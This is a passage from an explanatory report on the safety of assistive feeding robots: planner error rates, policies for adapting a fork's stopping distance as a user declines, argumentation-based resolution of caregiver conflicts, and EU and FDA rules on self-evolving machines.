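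Fan and colleagues tested two models on 200 new problems, such as stacking blocks safely and loading a ferry without overloading it. The better model broke a safety rule in 0% to 2% of its plans, depending on the type of problem, and the other in 0% to 4%. When the researchers described the problems in ordinary language instead of the formal notation from training, the better model's average rate of rule-breaking plans rose from 0.5% to 4%. This matters for assistive robots because care recipients will make their requests in ordinary language.

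A better planner also reduces the harm from a judge's mistakes. If 2% of plans were unsafe instead of 20%, the judge in the earlier calculation would let through about 20 unsafe bites a year instead of 250. Fan and colleagues found a similar benefit when they added a program that checks each plan and prompts the model to correct any errors. The trained model then succeeded on 97.5% of problems, up from 95.5%. The untrained model succeeded on only 25% with the same help, because its initial plans were rarely good.

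For simple tasks, a robot may not need a language model to put its actions in order. FEAST uses Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program, to plan switches between the fork, the cup and the mouth wiper. Such programs can enforce explicit safety rules as they search for a plan. In Fan and colleagues' tests, which had a five-minute limit, Fast Downward solved only 27% of one set of deliberately difficult problems and 15% of another, but FEAST's plans have only about three steps.

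### Choosing among plans that are already safe

Once a robot has ruled out the dangerous plans, scoring is a reasonable way to choose among the rest. The shoe-dressing robot's method would work well if, for example, a therapist had approved all six versions of an action for a particular person and the robot had a controller that responds when that person moves. The robot could then try a version, ask for a rating and adjust its penalties. A wrong guess might make putting on a shoe unpleasant, but it shouldn't injure anyone.

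Ramesh and Huang found that plans that passed the hard checks usually scored similarly, so changing the weights rarely changed which plan won. This suggests that designers can keep the scoring simple. But their criteria didn't include personal preferences. Two equally safe speeds can feel very different to someone with a sore foot, and that person's rating may be the robot's only way to choose between them.

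## Changing the robot's behaviour after it has been approved

When a therapist approves six ways for a robot to put on someone's shoe, the approval is based on the condition of the foot that day. A year later, the foot may hurt more or be harder to lift. Some people want the robot to keep learning so it can adapt to such changes, while others want its behaviour to stay as approved.

One argument for learning is that users' conditions can change. In the FEAST interviews, care recipients' energy varied within a day and their illnesses could progress. Clinicians have also remarked that fixed rules, like those in Shankar and colleagues' decision trees, don't adapt.

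The main argument against changing a robot after approval is that a test only covers the version tested. Suppose a robot retrains its network every night and delivers 90 bites a day. Even if all 90 succeed and count as independent trials, that version could still have a failure rate of up to 3.3%, and the next morning a new version starts with no record. A robot that didn't change could bring that upper limit below 1% after four days of such results.

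This argument is much weaker for a change within a range that engineers have already tested. If they have tested the arm at stopping distances from 6 to 10 centimetres, those tests still apply when the fork's stopping distance changes from 7 to 6.

### A year of declining neck mobility

Suppose that in January a diner can lean 10 centimetres forward to take a bite, and that she loses half a centimetre of that reach every month. The robot stops the fork 7 centimetres from her mouth, and the shortest approved distance is 6 centimetres. She can reach the fork until July, or until September if the robot moves it to 6 centimetres. By the following January she can lean only 4 centimetres, so no approved distance works. Someone then has to approve a shorter distance or let the robot place food inside her mouth.

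With continuous learning, the robot measures how far she leans and adjusts the distance by itself. It has to distinguish decline from a bad day, which is hard if it uses only the last seven days of data, as PARAssist does. If she leans 3 centimetres less on one day, that would lower a seven-day average by 0.43 centimetres, almost as much as a month of decline would. A 60-day average would fall by only 0.05 centimetres, but it would reflect the condition of her neck about a month earlier.

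The robot also affects what it measures. Once the fork comes closer, she doesn't need to lean as far, and the robot could treat this as further decline and move the fork closer still. A static check would stop it at 6 centimetres, but she might not notice before then because each change would be only a few millimetres.

If the robot changes only on request, the fork stays at 7 centimetres until she asks. The robot then checks the new distance against the range, and she tries it. If she dislikes it, she asks for the old one back. The most likely mistake is that the distance isn't updated when she needs it to be. She may strain for weeks because the loss is gradual or asking is tiring. If she has ALS, her speech may be failing too, so asking becomes harder as she needs to ask more often.

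Under the third policy, the robot follows the trend but changes nothing without approval. In May it might tell her that she is leaning 2 centimetres less than in January and offer to stop at 6.5 centimetres. If it made one proposal for each half-centimetre of decline, she would get about one a month, which is unlikely to tire her. The robot could also warn her therapist over the summer that it was about to run out of approved distances. For changes within a day, she could approve a rule once, such as stopping at 7 centimetres at lunch and 6 at dinner.

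| | Continuous learning | Only on request | Proposed, then approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is re-checked | The new value, if the robot stores one and has a range for it | The new value, which the user can also try | The new value and the evidence for it, and the user can try it |
| Who notices a wrong update | The user, perhaps only when the fork is too close | The user, at the next bite, though a missing update may go unnoticed | The approver, if they look properly |
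| How to reverse it | Restore the old value, or an earlier copy of the network, which loses everything learned since | Ask for the old value | Refuse the proposal, or restore the old value |

For distances near the face, proposals seem the best of the three, though they fail if the user approves everything. Continuous learning is more reasonable where a wrong guess does little harm, such as in timing the next bite once a clinician has set a minimum pause. But the home trials of Obi, FEAST, and Nanavati and colleagues' robot each lasted a week or less, so they can't show how well any of these policies would work over a year of decline.

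### When the caregiver disagrees

The diner might want the fork at 6 centimetres because she is tired, while her caregiver wants it at 7 because leaning forward exercises her neck. *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, 2026) gives a similar example of a caregiver who urges a reluctant patient to exercise more. Civit proposes resolving such conflicts through gradual argumentation, in which the robot weighs people's reasons.

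Each reason starts with a weight w between 0 and 1. It can support or attack an option, such as "slow", or another reason. The program then calculates a final strength for each reason and option:

- If E > 0, strength = w + (1 − w) × E² / (1 + E²)
- If E ≤ 0, strength = w − w × E² / (1 + E²)

Here E is the total strength of the supporters minus the total strength of the attackers. The robot chooses the option with the highest strength.

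Civit, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation*, apply this to a feeding robot that must choose between a slow and a fast pace. The user doesn't have to invent the weights. They rank the reasons, marking any that matter much more than others, and the program turns the ranking into numbers. The table shows two sets of weights, with links between the reasons that reproduce the published results:

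| Reason | Effect | Equal weights | Safety first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating slowly is boring | Attacks "slow" | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Eating slowly doesn't cause stress | Supports "slow" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The patient is vulnerable and must avoid stress | Supports the reason about stress | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Eating slowly leaves less time with a visiting niece | Supports "fast" | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The patient has something important to tell the niece, and would relax afterwards | Supports the reason about the visit and attacks the one about stress | 0.5 | 0.5 |
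| Eating fast carries a small risk of swallowing problems | Attacks "fast" | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| **Result** | | Fast, 0.505 to 0.500 | Slow, 0.54 to 0.45 |

In the last column, the important news raises the strength of the reason about the visit from 0.25 to 0.40. The swallowing risk has a strength of 0.75, so E for "fast" is 0.40 − 0.75 = −0.35. Both options start at 0.5, and the formula lowers "fast" to about 0.45.

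The user can see which reason decided the matter and dispute it, which is an advantage over a neural network. But as with other combined scores, other reasons can outweigh a safety risk. If the patient gives both reasons about the niece a weight of 1 and leaves the others as they are in the last column, "fast" wins by 0.529 to 0.523, even though the swallowing risk hasn't changed. For someone with a tracheostomy, a safe pace should therefore be a limit on the options rather than one of the reasons.

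*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to two people. The robot gives older adults tests of frailty, such as timing how long they take to stand up and walk. A caregiver may want the person to repeat a test that the person doesn't feel safe doing. Both give their reasons, and the robot adds its own observations, such as a detected risk of falling. "Repeat" and "don't repeat" start with equal weights. If they end in a tie, the robot can ask for more information or choose the more efficient option.

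Anyone can add or withdraw a reason, and the decision updates without retraining. However, Civit and colleagues prove that, in nearly all cases, each added reason for an option increases its lead over the others. An option with one supporting reason of weight 0.5 ends with a score of 0.60, while an option with three such reasons ends with 0.85. A talkative caregiver could therefore outweigh Henry Evans by giving three reasons before he has typed one.

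The method also doesn't specify who sets the weights, though whoever does largely decides the outcome. It would be more sensible to let the care recipient decide within the approved range, because the robot is putting a fork in their mouth. The caregiver could propose and explain changes, a clinician would set the range, and anyone present could stop the robot. Someone with dementia, like Brian Marquis, may need another person to approve some changes.

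Civit plans to let users contest the robot's decisions. The robot would also warn users of future decisions and wait for them to confirm. Civit has not yet run the user studies, which are meant to include robots that feed people.

### Which rules cover which robots

The rules for a robot depend largely on whether it is a medical device, and that depends mainly on what its manufacturer sells it for. For example, a feeding arm sold to compensate for a disability may be a medical device, while a robot that fetches drinks might be an ordinary machine.

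The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will apply to ordinary machines from 20 January 2027. Until then, a 2006 directive applies. The new regulation exempts machines specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories, but this probably wouldn't cover a robot that a company sells for everyday use at home. Where more specific EU law covers a risk, that law applies instead of the regulation.

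The regulation requires an outside body to assess "self-evolving" systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function, meaning a protective function whose failure could increase a risk. A network that only learns when a diner likes the next bite wouldn't need this assessment. But the same network would need it if the manufacturer relied on it to prevent choking by holding the arm back while she chewed, because that is a safety function.

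The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a certification company, interprets it as including trained models that no longer learn after sale. Under that interpretation, a manufacturer couldn't avoid the outside assessment by freezing the network. However, Intertek earns money from certification, so it would benefit from a broad interpretation.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, has postponed them. For AI in products, they now apply from 2 August 2028. Medical devices remain directly under the AI Act. For machinery, the European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by the same date.

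These requirements cover AI that is a safety component, or is itself the product, if the product needs an outside assessment. The 2026 amendment clarifies that AI meant solely for convenience or user assistance doesn't perform a safety function. But AI whose failure endangers people is still a safety component, so even a model that only learns how close to bring a fork might be one.

The current edition of ISO 13482, an international safety standard, dates from 2014 and covers "personal care robots". According to ISO, a second edition had reached its final draft by June 2026 and will cover service robots for personal and commercial use, but not medical or industrial robots. The new edition would therefore suit a robot that fetches drinks better than a feeding arm sold as a medical device.

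The US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers medical devices that use AI and go through one of the agency's three main reviews before sale. The guidance doesn't cover robots that aren't medical devices or that are exempt from those reviews.

### Whether a new setting counts as a change to the product

Under the Machinery Regulation, someone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A change counts only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. Changing the fork's distance from 7 to 6 centimetres within a range the manufacturer planned therefore doesn't count, whether the diner chose the new distance or the robot learned it.

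A care home that rewrote the software to bring the fork much closer might meet all three conditions. A private user who made the same change to their own robot, for their own use, wouldn't take on the manufacturer's duties.

The manufacturer must prevent changes to settings, even planned ones, that could create a hazardous situation, whether a person makes them or the machine generates them while learning. So the law applies the same test to stated and inferred preferences, and a range check like FEAST's can help meet it. The original risk assessment must also cover the hazards of any learning the manufacturer intends.

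Some of the other requirements would help people notice and reverse a bad update. The robot has to keep evidence of changes to its software or configuration. A robot with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The robot's software-based safety systems must record data on their decisions, and the manufacturer has to keep that data for a year.

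The AI Act has a separate test for high-risk systems already on the market when its requirements start to apply. They come under the requirements only if their design later changes significantly. Choosing a distance that the design already offers presumably isn't such a change, but replacing the network that locates the diner's mouth might be. ISO 13482 doesn't settle the question, because it contains safety requirements, not rules for when a product needs a new legal approval.

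The FDA lets a manufacturer get changes to a device approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. If the FDA accepts the plan as part of its review, the manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for each change. The plan is for modifications to the device, such as retraining its network. A diner who picks a distance the FDA has already reviewed is presumably using the device as intended rather than modifying it.

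A plan for the diner whose neck function is declining might let the robot learn a stopping distance between 6 and 10 centimetres, and specify how the manufacturer would test each new version of the network. The plan would cover her until September. After that, she would need a shorter distance or food placed inside her mouth, and the manufacturer would probably need a new review unless the plan included those changes too.
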